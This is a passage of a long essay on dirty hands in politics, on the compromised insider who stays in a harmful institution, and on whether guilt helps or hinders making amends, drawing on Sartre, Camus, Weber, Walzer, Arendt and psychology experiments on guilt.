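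Sartre and the Communist Party already distrusted each other. In *A Fellow Traveler of the Communist Party* (Sartre, 1974), an interview recorded in 1972, he recalled that during the occupation Communists had refused to work with his resistance group, saying that the Nazis had freed him from a prison camp to spy for them. When they wanted him on their writers' committee in 1943, they laughed and called the accusation a misunderstanding. Hugo's party in the play similarly changes its account of the past when its policy changes.

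When the play opened, Sartre said that he was not taking sides. In a 1964 interview he said that he had never thought Hugo right against Hoederer, and that Hoederer was the man he would like to be if he were a revolutionary. Jeanson's *Sartre por ele próprio*, a study of Sartre, describes Hoederer as trying to bring Hugo to adulthood, which for Sartre meant leaving innocence behind. This sympathy for Hoederer fits the scenes between the two men, where he is much more attractive than Hugo. It fits the last act less well, since the men who come to shoot Hugo have inherited Hoederer's policy.

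Sartre's opinion of the play may also have changed with his politics. From 1952 to 1956 he was an ally of the Communists, though never a party member. In 1952, when he was the star guest at a peace congress in Vienna, he tried to stop a production of the play there, and from then on he allowed it only where the local Communist party agreed. This was roughly what Hoederer would have advised. Sartre was also judging his own play by whom it helped, a habit Orwell had complained of.

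### Camus's bomber

Early in *Dirty Hands*, Hugo says he could stand in the path of a grand duke with a bomb, as Russian revolutionaries used to do. Louis tells him that he is fifty years out of date. The year after Sartre's play opened, Albert Camus put those revolutionaries on stage in *Les justes* (*The Just Assassins*; Camus, 1949), which is based on the killing of Grand Duke Sergei in Moscow in 1905.

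Kaliayev, a poet, is waiting with the bomb when the Grand Duke's carriage arrives, but he sees the Duke's young niece and nephew inside and doesn't throw it. He goes back to his comrades and asks them to judge him, offering to throw the bomb after all if they decide that the children must die.

Stepan, who has been flogged in prison, is furious. He says that because Kaliayev spared two children, thousands of Russian children will go on dying of hunger for years. Dora, who makes the bombs, asks whether Stepan could shoot a child at point-blank range with his eyes open. He says he could if the organisation ordered it, and she asks why he has just shut his eyes. She also argues that people would come to hate a revolution that killed children. The group sides with Kaliayev, and two days later he kills the Grand Duke, who is travelling without the children.

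Kaliayev is harder to accuse than Hugo. He says that killing children is against his honour, which sounds like concern for himself, but he stopped because he saw two sad children in their best clothes. He also lets other people overrule him, which someone guarding his own purity would hardly do.

Stepan's calculation is weaker than it sounds, because the bomb would certainly have killed the two children, while whether the Grand Duke's death would feed anyone depended on a long series of other events. The Tsar kept his throne for another twelve years. Camus did make the choice easier, though, by giving Kaliayev a second chance. If that evening had been the only opportunity, Dora would have needed to say how much she was willing to lose to spare the children.

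Kaliayev is also tempted to take comfort in his own death, which calms him when he is troubled by the thought that he has become a murderer. Dora imagines the scaffold as an even greater happiness than dying in the attack. Accepting death for a killing shows that one takes the killing seriously, but it does nothing for the victim, and someone who looks forward to dying may kill more readily.

### Weber's two ethics

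The sociologist Max Weber gave realists like Hoederer much of their vocabulary in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture to students in Munich soon after Germany had lost the war and overthrown its emperor. He contrasted an ethic of conviction, whose followers do what is right and leave the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, whose followers answer for the results they could have foreseen. Weber thought that politics works through force, that anyone who wants to save his soul should look for another occupation, and that a politician who won't meet evil with force is responsible for its spread.

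On this account Hoederer follows the ethic of responsibility, while Hugo follows the ethic of conviction and is prepared to kill for it. Weber had met people like Hugo, and noticed that those who preach love against violence often call the next day for one last act of violence to end all violence.

Weber denied that an ethic of conviction is the same as irresponsibility, or an ethic of responsibility the same as unprincipled opportunism. Near the end of his lecture he described a mature person who feels responsible for consequences with his whole heart and who at some point says, like Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Weber found this moving, and concluded that the two ethics complete each other and that only someone who has both has a vocation for politics. He gave no rule for recognising when such a person should stop. People who quote him against refusers usually leave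 this passage out.

The contrast is also too sharp, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A person who thinks a few acts are always forbidden can still weigh consequences in everything else he does. The encyclopedia adds that Weber exaggerated the role of violence in politics, though understandably at the time.

### Is it irresponsible to refuse force?

Modern writers on dirty hands have turned Weber's warning into a duty. They say that a leader who won't order something terrible when it is necessary has failed at the job. In *Seductions of Power*, Hall (2026) asks whom this advice is for and how a responsible person would receive it.

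Suppose security officials tell a president that a prisoner knows where a bomb is and that she must authorise torture. In the philosopher's example, the officials are right. A real president has to believe that they have the right man, that he knows the location, that he will tell the truth under torture, and that the police will get there in time. If she is 80 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The chance that torture is both needed and successful is lower still, because the police might have found the bomb anyway.

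A utilitarian may still tell her to go ahead, since 41 per cent of several hundred lives is a great many. But she has further reasons for doubt. Officials nearly always say that this time it is necessary, and Hall thinks that most such claims have been false. He also argues that torture produces a lot of false information, which would make 80 per cent too high an estimate for the third step.

*Dirty Hands Defended* (Eggert 2023) recalls a real case in which a threat of torture got a kidnapper to talk but did not save his victim. In 2002, Frankfurt's deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered his officers to threaten the kidnapper to find out where he was holding an eleven-year-old boy. They had the right man, and the threat worked, but the boy was already dead. Daschner could not have known that, and many Germans sympathised with him. But the examples assume certainty, and Daschner could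 not be certain of what mattered most, whether the boy could still be saved.

Hall's second reason concerns the leader's vanity, which Weber called the politician's mortal enemy. Hall finds something seductive in a theory that presents leaders who order terrible things as martyrs ruining themselves for the rest of us, a picture that would have appealed to Hugo. A leader who likes that picture is a poor judge of whether the terrible thing is necessary.

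The charge of irresponsibility also assumes that the official's role is already settled. If a president's job is to protect citizens by whatever works, she fails at it when she refuses. But people set limits on her office, partly because they didn't trust anyone in it to decide alone when to ignore those limits, and an official who keeps to them may be doing the job properly. Hoederer makes the same assumption when he tells Hugo that a party is a tool whose only goal is power. Hugo thinks its goal is to make its ideas win, and Hoederer can't settle that disagreement by pointing out that Hugo's way would lose.

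Hall applies the argument to citizens too. They rarely have the information to tell a necessary crime from an ordinary one, so a theory that makes them more forgiving mostly helps politicians who want less scrutiny.

He concedes that his arguments are not decisive, and that a leader whose only reason for refusing is to keep herself innocent can fairly be accused of moral self-indulgence. He says less about how self-deception can favour refusal. A leader who does nothing often escapes blame, and she can as easily persuade herself that force would have failed as another leader can persuade himself that it will work. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there. Its members had reasons, including the recent murder of ten Belgian peacekeepers, and some surely thought they were being prudent.

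Hall's argument against torturing prisoners does not support governments that refuse to send soldiers to protect people from a massacre, because sending soldiers for that purpose is not a crime like torture. A president who doubts her advisers when they say torture is necessary should doubt them as much when they say nothing can be done to stop a massacre.

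## Romanticizing the compromised insider

Hall worried that theories of dirty hands make martyrs of leaders who order terrible things. People with far less power can also see themselves as martyrs. A compromised insider stays in an institution she thinks is doing harm so that she can influence it. She might be an official under a brutal government or a researcher at an AI company she considers reckless.

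The compromised insider may be right to stay, but she romanticizes her position when she takes pride in having dirtied her hands and treats her suffering as proof of a depth that people who refused don't have. Martin, the chemist who began composing his refusal before he had finished reading the job offer, was pleased with his clean hands. A chemist with the same fault could take the job and be just as pleased with himself for bearing it.

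### The guilty politician

The most quoted expression of this attitude is Walzer's remark about the moral politician in *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". Walzer reasons that a man who was only moral would have clean hands, while one who was only a politician would pretend that his were clean. In his example, the politician has a prisoner tortured to find hidden bombs. Walzer thinks the politician's willingness to admit his guilt and bear it is then the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for the job.

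This evidence is unreliable because the politician controls it. If he knows that voters look for guilt, he can display it whether or not he feels any. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, record the related complaint that the idea of dirty hands gives evil people a convenient excuse for almost any political decision.

Walzer saw part of the danger. He described the "suffering servant", a type he found in Weber's lecture, who lies, intrigues and sends men to their deaths with a heavy heart, and tells us that we can't know how much his duty makes him suffer. Walzer agreed that we can't, because the man himself decides how much he must suffer. Walzer suspected such people of masochism or hypocrisy, though he allowed that the suspicion is often wrong. He also objected that the man's crimes are limited only by his own capacity for suffering, when they should be limited by ours.

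For that reason Walzer preferred the assassins in Camus's play, who accept execution. Imagining a penalty that fits the crime at least makes people look closely at the crime. But he admitted that most politicians are never punished for such acts, and he could suggest only that the rest of us keep insisting on the rules.

Walzer's essay also contains a good test of guilt. Commanders sometimes give blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad, so that nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer thought this a kindness to men who believe the execution is right but feel guilty anyway. But suppose that one of them thinks the prisoner is innocent and has joined the squad for some pressing political reason. If the chance that his rifle held a blank comforts him, he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence seriously, since the prisoner is dead either way. An insider could apply the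 same test by asking herself whether she would feel better if a colleague signed the memo in her place.

### Whether a good politician has to suffer

The political theorist Demetris Tillyris (2019) argues in *Dirty Hands and Suffering* that good politicians need not suffer. He calls the usual view that they must "no pain, no gain" and thinks it defeats itself, because if politics regularly requires dirty acts, decent people who suffer over each one will either grow numb or leave.

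Tillyris also questions the assumption that inner conflict has to hurt. People who find it painful conclude that something is wrong with them, then treat that conclusion as a reason it should hurt. He traces the assumption to Plato's view that a healthy soul is harmonious, which he thinks nobody has shown to be true. He prefers Stuart Hampshire's idea of guilty knowledge. An experienced politician knows in advance that she will often choose between evils, and knows what is lost when she makes those choices, but she needn't feel guilty about them.

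Tillyris's examples are Hoederer and Winston Churchill. Walzer suspected that Hoederer was a suffering servant, but Tillyris thinks he is perfectly calm. Their disagreement over a character in a play suggests that voters have little hope of knowing what a real politician feels.

Churchill is an awkward example for a different reason. According to Tillyris, he understood the moral cost of bombing German cities and accepted it without anguish. But a note in the same article cites Alex Bellamy, who found no sign that Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when it began. Bellamy thought Churchill distanced himself from it only once it was no longer necessary and the public had turned against it. Observers can't easily tell whether a leader is calm because he has accepted the moral cost or because he has ignored it.

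Insiders who feel no guilt about their compromises can still be romanticized. Tillyris quotes with approval Churchill's remark about the "inward excitement" that comes from weighing terrible things for a long time. Hall's warning about leaders who like to see themselves as martyrs applies equally to anyone who enjoys that excitement.

Christina Nick (2019) defends the feeling in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*. In a case like Jim's, she imagines a hostage who kills one fellow captive because the criminal holding them will otherwise kill all three. Neither a bystander's regret nor the lorry driver's agent-regret fits the hostage, because she chose to kill, while full remorse would imply that she had no justification.

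Nick thinks the hostage should feel "tragic-remorse", a term Nick takes from Stephen de Wijze. The hostage would make the same choice again, but she has violated something she holds dear and should try to make amends to the people she harmed. On Nick's account, the feeling keeps the hostage from forgetting what she overrode and makes sense of her apologising for a justified act. The prospect of feeling it also makes people search harder for another way out.

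Nick admits that people can use tragic-remorse to gain attention or sympathy, and she calls that a sham. Such people also lose the benefit of searching for another way out, because the prospect of remorse prompts that search only if they dread it. A person who expects remorse to ennoble her has a reason to stop looking early. Making amends is better evidence of sincerity than the feeling is. If the hostage described her burden to interviewers for years and never wrote to the dead man's family, we would be right to doubt her.

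Nick also quotes David Shugarman, who calls the usual picture of the leader with dirty hands "highly romanticized" because it shows one strong man deciding alone. She replies that in a democracy ministers, officials and sometimes voters share the responsibility, which makes it harder for any of them to pose as the one person who bears everyone's guilt.

### Pity for the person who did it

In the speech to his generals that Bennett quoted, Himmler praised men who overcame their pity. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (Arendt, 1963), a report on the trial of the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, the political thinker Hannah Arendt suggested that Himmler redirected this pity so that the killers felt it for themselves. A man who might have been appalled by what he was doing to his victims thought instead about the dreadful sights his duty made him watch and how heavy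 his task was.

Arendt was inferring what went on in the killers' minds, and some historians think she misjudged Eichmann. But her explanation accounts for the otherwise puzzling fact that men could feel sick at what they were doing and keep doing it. It would be wrong to compare an ordinary official with these men, but she may notice herself doing something similar on a much smaller scale if she comes home from a meeting about evicting families and mostly wants her husband to understand how hard the meeting was.

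Israelis have a phrase, "shooting and crying", for soldiers who fight and afterwards speak movingly about what the fighting did to them. Critics have applied it to *The Seventh Day*, a book of conversations in which young kibbutz members described their distress after the 1967 war. They have also used it for *Waltz with Bashir* (2008), Ari Folman's animated film about his time as a soldier in Lebanon in 1982, when Israeli flares lit two refugee camps while Israel's Lebanese allies massacred people inside. The critics say that such works present the soldier as the victim and let audiences admire the army for its soldiers' sensitivity. The Israeli columnist Gideon Levy called Folman's film propaganda.

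Its defenders can answer that a soldier who weeps at least knows that something terrible happened, and that civilians often learn about a war from people like him. Folman's film ends with real footage of the dead and of women wailing in the camps, so it is hard to argue that he wanted viewers to think only about him. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, publishes soldiers' accounts of what they did in the occupied territories. A soldier who describes which house his unit demolished, and on what orders, gives people more to act on than one who describes only how the war changed him.

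Confession can be a kind of boast. In 1947 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that physicists had "known sin". According to second-hand accounts that differ in wording, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, remarked that people sometimes confess to a sin to take credit for it. The remark may be unfair to Oppenheimer, who in 1949 advised the government against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

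### How staying changes people

Insiders often say that those who left did nothing, and many Germans said so after 1945. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (Arendt, 2023), a lecture from the 1960s, Arendt reported their argument that they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things, while people who withdrew had thought only of their precious souls. The writer Frank Thiess told the novelist Thomas Mann, who had spent the Nazi years in exile, that authors who stayed in Germany were morally finer than those who had watched from "the best seats".

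Arendt answered that the people who talked this way were mostly not conspirators but civil servants whose expertise the regime needed to run the country. She also held that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought the Nazis relied on this, introducing measures against the Jews gradually. At each step, officials accepted the new measure on the ground that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

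The legal philosopher David Luban (2022) explains in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* how an official might come to accept a policy she dislikes. She can't attack it openly, because her colleagues would stop inviting her to the meetings where she hopes to soften it, so she plays along. When she sees that nobody else at the table objects, she wonders whether the policy is really so bad. Her colleagues see that she doesn't object either and wonder the same thing, so she weakens their judgement as well as her own.

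James Thomson saw something like this in Washington. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club, which gave his article on the Vietnam War an award. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he asked what had become of the doubters in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, and answered that their colleagues had made them feel at home.

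George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war and became the in-house devil's advocate. The others occasionally invited him to speak. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for righteousness and that the others felt good because they had listened, but the war kept growing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson confessed that he had felt dignified and accepted when his superior called him his "favorite dove".

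Thomson said the "effectiveness trap" kept such men quiet. An official's most important asset is his reputation for being effective, which he can lose by objecting too often. So he gives way on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one, then gives way again for the same reason. He doesn't resign either, because he would lose even his small chance of doing good. Thomson noticed that even very senior men, whose wealth and place in history were secure, behaved this way.

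Because the doubters understood the war's critics, their superiors also used them to calm those critics. One colleague of Thomson's spent three-quarters of his working day on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He thought a dissenter who accepts this role gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. Everyone knows what he will say and allows for it beforehand. Hirschman also saw that an insider may feel less able to leave as the institution gets worse, because he becomes surer that only his presence prevents something worse still. Since he also takes any improvement as a sign that he is succeeding, neither improvement nor decline can persuade him to go.

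### Insiders who prevented harm

Thomson allowed that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left at once, and he did not conclude that Ball should have done either. Luban goes further and argues that Arendt's position is too stark. He cites two lawyers who stayed in office under Hitler and, he says, saved lives.

Helmuth James von Moltke, an opponent of the Nazis, worked as a lawyer in the Abwehr, the intelligence service that had also employed Bonhoeffer. The regime executed him in 1945. Bernhard Lösener was a convinced Nazi and the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In 1935 he flew to Nuremberg to help draft the laws that took away Jews' citizenship and banned them from marrying other Germans. He later claimed that he had fought the persecution from within the ministry.

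Luban reasons that if officials had room to do good even under Hitler, officials in less repressive governments probably have more. He admits that this doesn't always follow. He knew of an American government lawyer whose superiors fired her immediately after she told the Reagan administration that it would be illegal to give tax exemptions to universities that discriminated by race.

Luban does not claim that his two lawyers were typical. Their cases show that an insider may prevent harm, but not how often this happens. After the war Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, joked that more people seemed to have joined the July 1944 plot against Hitler than had been living in Germany at the time. For every insider like Moltke, many officials kept the trains and tax offices running, helped nobody, and later remembered themselves as a restraining influence.

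### What separates a serious insider from a romantic

From outside, and perhaps to themselves, the two can look alike, since both work late and both feel bad. But someone who is really trying to prevent harm can usually produce three things that the romantic can't:

- **An aim she has stated.** It has to be specific enough that she could fail. "Preventing something worse" won't do, because she can always imagine something worse.
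- **A limit she fixed in advance.** Before the pressure begins, she writes down what she will not sign and what would make her leave, and gives the list to a friend who will hold her to it. If she waits, she will be setting the limit with the judgement that staying has already worn down.
- **Results that other people can check.** Somebody who doesn't depend on her word should be able to find out what she changed.

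George Ball had a clear aim, and his arguments were on record. But those he argued with seem never to have had to fear that he would resign over a particular decision, and the bombing he opposed went ahead. He left in the autumn of 1966. If he had told the president early on which step would make him resign and publicly explain why, he might have had more influence, or he might have lost his job sooner.

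A limit can also be in the wrong place. If Moltke had resolved to resign as soon as the regime committed some great crime, he would have left early and could not have helped the people he later helped. A limit on an insider's own acts is usually more useful than a limit on what the institution does. Lösener needed one before he flew to Nuremberg. Erica Newland, a lawyer in the US Justice Department under Trump who knew his career, feared that she would have been the kind of official who won exemptions in the Nuremberg Laws for people of partly Jewish descent and felt that these exemptions justified staying.

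Checking results is hardest in a dictatorship, where an insider who reveals what he has done will probably die for it. Even there, some records are more reliable than others. Moltke described his work in letters to his wife, who hid them in her beehives. Lösener wrote his memoir in 1950, when he had good reason to present himself favorably. It appeared in 1961, after his death, because supporters of a former colleague wanted to defend that colleague's past.

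Someone can meet all three conditions and still be wrong to stay. Suppose an official sets out to get a hundred families exempted from a deportation order, signs nothing she had sworn not to sign, and can prove that all hundred are still in their homes. Her office may still have deported ten thousand other families with her help.

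## Guilt that turns inward

The official who protected a hundred families while her office deported ten thousand would have reason to feel guilty. Her guilt might lead her to look for the families she helped deport. Or it might keep her awake wondering what sort of person she has become, and leave her too tired to look for them. Guilt is self-focused when the guilty person attends mainly to her own badness, or to getting rid of the feeling, rather than to the people she harmed. Critics say this kind of guilt takes up the attention and energy needed to repair the harm.

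### The critics

Iris Murdoch, a British novelist and philosopher, thought that people become better mainly by learning to see what is outside themselves accurately. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she described the self as constantly drawing attention back to itself. She did not think that self-reproach cures this, because people find their faults as interesting as their merits. She wrote that ideas of guilt and punishment can be "the most subtle tool of the ingenious self". A man who insults his sister and spends a week examining his cruelty may feel that he is atoning, even though he has not called her all week.

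Williams's self-indulgent man admires himself and Murdoch's may loathe himself, but both are thinking about themselves when they should be thinking about someone else. Murdoch advised attending to something outside oneself and distrusting minute study of one's own motives. That would help the brother, but a man who keeps hitting his wife has to find out what sets him off, which requires thinking about himself.

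The American poet Audre Lorde made a more political complaint in "The Uses of Anger", a talk she gave to a women's studies conference in 1981. She was describing white feminists who responded to Black women's anger about racism by saying how bad it made them feel. All too often, she said, guilt is "just another name for impotence", and it protects people from learning anything that might oblige them to change. She allowed that guilt can be useful if it leads to change, but said it is then no longer guilt but the beginning of knowledge. This makes her claim hard to refute, since any guilt that does some good stops counting as guilt. If we keep the ordinary meaning of the word, she was predicting that guilty people will often become defensive and do nothing, which psychologists can test.

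Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, thought guilt was the wrong idea for many injustices. *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, discusses people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. No single shopper has wronged a particular seamstress, and Young wanted to keep the word "guilt" for people whose own acts directly caused a harm. In her view, shoppers have a forward-looking responsibility to join with others to change how the trade works. She thought blaming them makes them defensive, or so absorbed in the state of their own souls that they forget about the factories.

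In her foreword to Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objects that if a shopper has a responsibility to help change the clothing trade and does nothing for ten years, she is surely guilty of having done nothing. That seems right, because a responsibility that nobody can be guilty of neglecting is little more than a suggestion. Young might still be right that telling the shopper she is guilty would not get her to act.

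In "White Psychodrama" (2023), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright applied a similar thought to American arguments about race. Many white Americans believe in racial equality but are uncomfortable living in a country where white families own far more than Black ones. Bright's "repenters" respond by feeling guilty and seeking absolution, and his "repressers" insist that nothing is wrong. Some intellectuals of colour make a living by supplying one side or the other. The wealth gap stays much the same, and Bright advises people of colour to keep out of the drama and work on material conditions. His essay is an interpretation, and he does not show that repenters do less about wealth than other people. Somebody might read books about her own privilege and also vote to raise her own taxes. But if a repenter's aim is to stop feeling uncomfortable, she has reason to prefer the books, because they cost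 her less.

### What guilt is good for

Williams also gives the best reply to the critics of guilt. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993) he wrote that what a person has done points in one direction towards what happened to others, and in another towards what he is. Guilt is mainly about what happened to others, and shame about what the person is. On this account a man who broods on his own wickedness is closer to shame than to guilt, and the critics have been attacking a mixture of the two. Williams thought guilt could turn a man towards the people he has injured, but couldn't by itself help him understand how he came to injure them.

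Guilt also matters to the person wronged. Suppose a friend crashes your car, pays for the repairs the same day, and cheerfully tells you he doesn't feel bad about it. You have lost no money, but you would probably not lend him the car again. If he had felt bad, you would have known that he understood he had wronged you.

Psychologists who defend guilt think it mainly helps to maintain relationships, by prompting people to confess, apologise and make amends. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, a review of the research, traces the experiments back to the 1960s and describes one by Dennis Regan and two colleagues. In 1972 a man in a shopping centre asked women to take his photograph, but the camera would not work, and he told some of them that they had broken it. A little later each woman passed a shopper whose torn bag was dropping sweets. Of the women he had blamed, 55 per cent told the shopper,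 compared with 15 per cent of the others. The shopper had nothing to do with the camera, so guilt seems to have made these women more helpful in general. Later researchers have found this effect harder to reproduce.

### Paying with pain

If guilty people want above all to put things right, it is unclear why they would punish themselves. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg suspected that they do so when they can't put things right. They called this the Dobby effect, after the elf in the Harry Potter books who irons his own hands, and tested it in *When Guilt Evokes Self-Punishment* (Nelissen and Zeelenberg, 2009).

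Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt* describes two experiments. In the first, people imagined that they had failed an exam because they had not studied. They were much less keen to go on a ski trip with friends if they could retake the course only the following year, with extra tuition for their parents to pay, than if they could retake it in the spring. In the second, people played a computer game to win points for a partner, who was really the computer, and the researchers led some to think they had let the partner down. Those who could not make up for it set higher penalties for their own wrong answers in the next round, while those who could did not punish themselves.

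The ski trip is weak evidence, since a student who has just cost his parents a term's fees might stay at home to save them money. The game is better evidence, because the penalties did not benefit the partner.

In *Moral Masochism*, Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues asked 46 students to write about the time they had felt most guilty, the time they had felt most sad, or their last trip to the grocer's. The students then gave themselves electric shocks and could turn the voltage up or down each time. After the researchers excluded five students who had guessed the study's purpose, the guilty group averaged 53.5 volts, the sad group 43.7 and the grocery group 43.1. Students who chose stronger shocks also reported a larger fall in guilt afterwards, though this correlation (0.57) came from only 13 people. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers added 24 more students. The shocks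 may have been too mild to call painful, since colleagues who tried the device began to find them unpleasant at about 56 volts on average, slightly above the guilty group's average.

In an earlier study, people who recalled rejecting someone kept a hand in ice water for longer than those who recalled an ordinary conversation. According to Discover, they afterwards reported less than half as much guilt as people who had put a hand in warm water, though this did nothing for the people they had rejected. Murdoch described this pattern, in which a person suffers, feels purified and has not yet thought of doing anything for the person he hurt.

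Nelissen later offered a kinder explanation, that self-punishment is a way of showing the victim that one is sorry. In *Guilt induced self-punishment as a sign of remorse* (Nelissen, 2012), he had 85 women play a game in which a second player won lottery tickets only if the participant did well, and told half of them that the other player had got nothing because of them. Each woman then chose the strength of the shocks she would receive for wrong answers in a quiz, though nobody actually got a shock. Some women chose alone, some in front of a stranger, and some in front of the other player. Guilty women chose stronger shocks than the rest only when their victim was in the room.

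If so, self-punishment is less self-absorbed than it looks. But each of the six groups had only about 14 women, and the result is hard to reconcile with the shock study by Inbar and colleagues, whose students punished themselves although the people they had wronged were not there. Later work has not always supported the idea that guilt serves relationships. *Examining the role of relational utility in guilt and regret*, a 2024 paper, reports two failed attempts to repeat another of Nelissen's findings, that people's guilt depends on how much the relationship is worth to them.

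### Paying with someone else's money

Even when guilty people compensate their victims, they may take the compensation from someone else. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports a series of experiments in which people who had been made to feel guilty could divide things among several people, including the one they had let down. They gave the victim more, and took it from the other people's shares rather than their own.

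Suppose a manager has thirty hours of help to divide equally among herself and two colleagues, and she has just embarrassed one of them in a meeting. If she gives him fifteen hours, keeps ten and leaves the other colleague five, she will feel that she has made amends, but the extra five hours will have come from the other colleague's share. The official with the hundred exemptions could do the same by moving a family she had treated badly to the top of the list, which would push another family off it.

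People who feel guilty may not favour the victim for long. In one of these experiments, people divided things up twice. Those who felt guilty were generous to the victim the first time, but no more generous than anyone else the second time.

In five experiments, the psychologist Ilona de Hooge found that guilty people felt less guilty and were less willing to make amends when a third person had repaired the damage (*The exemplary social emotion guilt*, 2012). She took this as evidence that they care more about whether the damage has been repaired than about their relationship with the victim. Their relief that someone else has helped at least sets them apart from the old woman in Dostoevsky's story, who wanted the onion to be hers. The relief goes too far if it also cancels the apology, because a stranger who mends a broken window can't apologise on behalf of the boy who broke it.

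### Guilt about what one's group has done

Lorde, Young and Bright were all writing about wrongs that a whole group benefits from, and psychologists have also studied this kind of guilt. *White guilt and racial compensation* (Iyer, Leach and Crosby, 2003) reported two studies of white Americans. People felt guiltier if they thought of their own group as the one discriminating. Those who felt guiltier were more likely to support affirmative action when its purpose was to compensate African Americans, but no more likely to support other efforts to promote equality. Guilt seems to move people to make amends rather than to pursue equality more broadly.

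Three years later, Leach, Iyer and Pedersen compared guilt with anger among non-Aboriginal Australians in *Anger and guilt about ingroup advantage explain the willingness for political action* (2006). Those who felt guilty about their advantages over Aboriginal people tended to agree, in the abstract, that the system owed compensation. But guilt did not explain who was willing to take political action for it, whereas anger strongly did. Lorde had made a similar point about anger in 1981.

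Both papers relied on people's answers to questions, so they can't establish that anger causes action. People who already go to protests may have learned there to be angry. Being willing to act is also different from acting, and the title of the 2006 paper slightly overstates its results on guilt. Still, anger might plausibly move people to act more than guilt does, because angry people have somebody else to be angry with, such as a minister who could change the law, whereas guilty people have only themselves.

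### Adding up the experiments

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between Guilt and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 46 papers covering 17,248 people. In the experiments that made some participants feel guilty and compared them with others, guilt increased helping by 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen guilty participant would be more helpful than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 57 times in 100, against 50 if guilt made no difference. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations (about 63 times in 100) when the person they could help was their own victim, and 0.12 (about 53 times in 100) when it was anyone else.

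The difference between victims and other people fits what de Hooge's team had found, but 15 of the 38 results came from that team, so some agreement is to be expected. Tang and colleagues also found that people who are generally prone to guilt are more helpful, with a correlation of 0.36. The correlation was highest for compensating someone (0.53) and close to zero for forgiving people (0.07) and looking after the environment (−0.02). Most of those studies had people rate both their own guilt and their own helpfulness, so people who like to describe themselves as conscientious may have inflated the figures.

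Making strangers feel guilty to change what they do works even less well. A later meta-analysis of guilt appeals, such as charity advertisements, found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations across 26 studies and 7,512 participants. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* (2023) reports that such appeals can backfire when they hold the audience explicitly responsible for someone's suffering. Young would have expected this. The finding is consistent with the results about victims, because the laboratory participants believed they had let somebody down, while a person reading an advertisement may think the accusation is unfair.

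People can also avoid guilt by not finding out. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, had 7,978 people divide money between themselves and someone else. They were more generous when they were told how their choice would affect the other person than when they could choose not to know, and those prone to guilt responded more strongly to the information. Being watched by strangers made almost no difference. An official who feels terrible in general but never asks where the deported families went may be protecting herself in the same way.

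### Altruists and AI safety workers

Effective altruists, who try to give their money or working lives where these will do the most good, have an unusual problem with guilt because there is always another person they could have helped. Julia Wise, one of the best-known members of the movement, once wept over a candy apple because its price could have gone towards a mosquito net for somebody at risk of malaria. The people she felt guilty about really were in danger, but she could never have done enough to relieve the guilt. She and her husband later set aside money that she was allowed to spend only on herself. In a blog post called "Cheerfully", she recommended giving up what one can give up gladly.

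Nate Soares wrote the blog series "Replacing Guilt", mostly in 2015, for readers in this position. That year he also became head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He began with listless guilt, his term for a vague sense of not doing enough, and advised readers who had it to find something they actually wanted to fight for. He advised readers who felt guilty about a particular habit, such as playing games until four in the morning, to treat each lapse as information about what triggers it. Soares accepted that the threat of guilt can be useful, since it may keep a person from ever doing something they would feel terrible about. But someone who feels guilty every evening has evidence that the threat isn't working.

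This is good advice for the readers Soares had in mind, who already cared a great deal and were making themselves miserable, but it would be bad advice for someone whose guilt was justified. If George took the laboratory job and felt guilty every evening, he might train himself out of the feeling and make poison gas more calmly and productively. Soares did tell people to examine what they were doing, but the part of his advice that makes them feel better is easier to follow.

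Some people think that altruists would give less without guilt. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. Francis Flynn and Rebecca Schaumberg reported in 2012 that employees prone to guilt work harder and are more attached to their organisations. But a person prone to guilt may seldom feel it, because she works hard enough to avoid it. We can therefore learn little from this finding about someone who feels guilty all the time however hard she works.

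The best evidence on burnout comes from activists. For *Fighting Racism, Battling Burnout* (2019), Paul Gorski interviewed thirty American racial justice activists whose work burnout had disrupted. They blamed their own emotional involvement, the scale of the problem, attacks from opponents and the way activists treat each other. Because all thirty had burned out, the interviews can't show whether activists who feel guilty burn out more often than those who don't.

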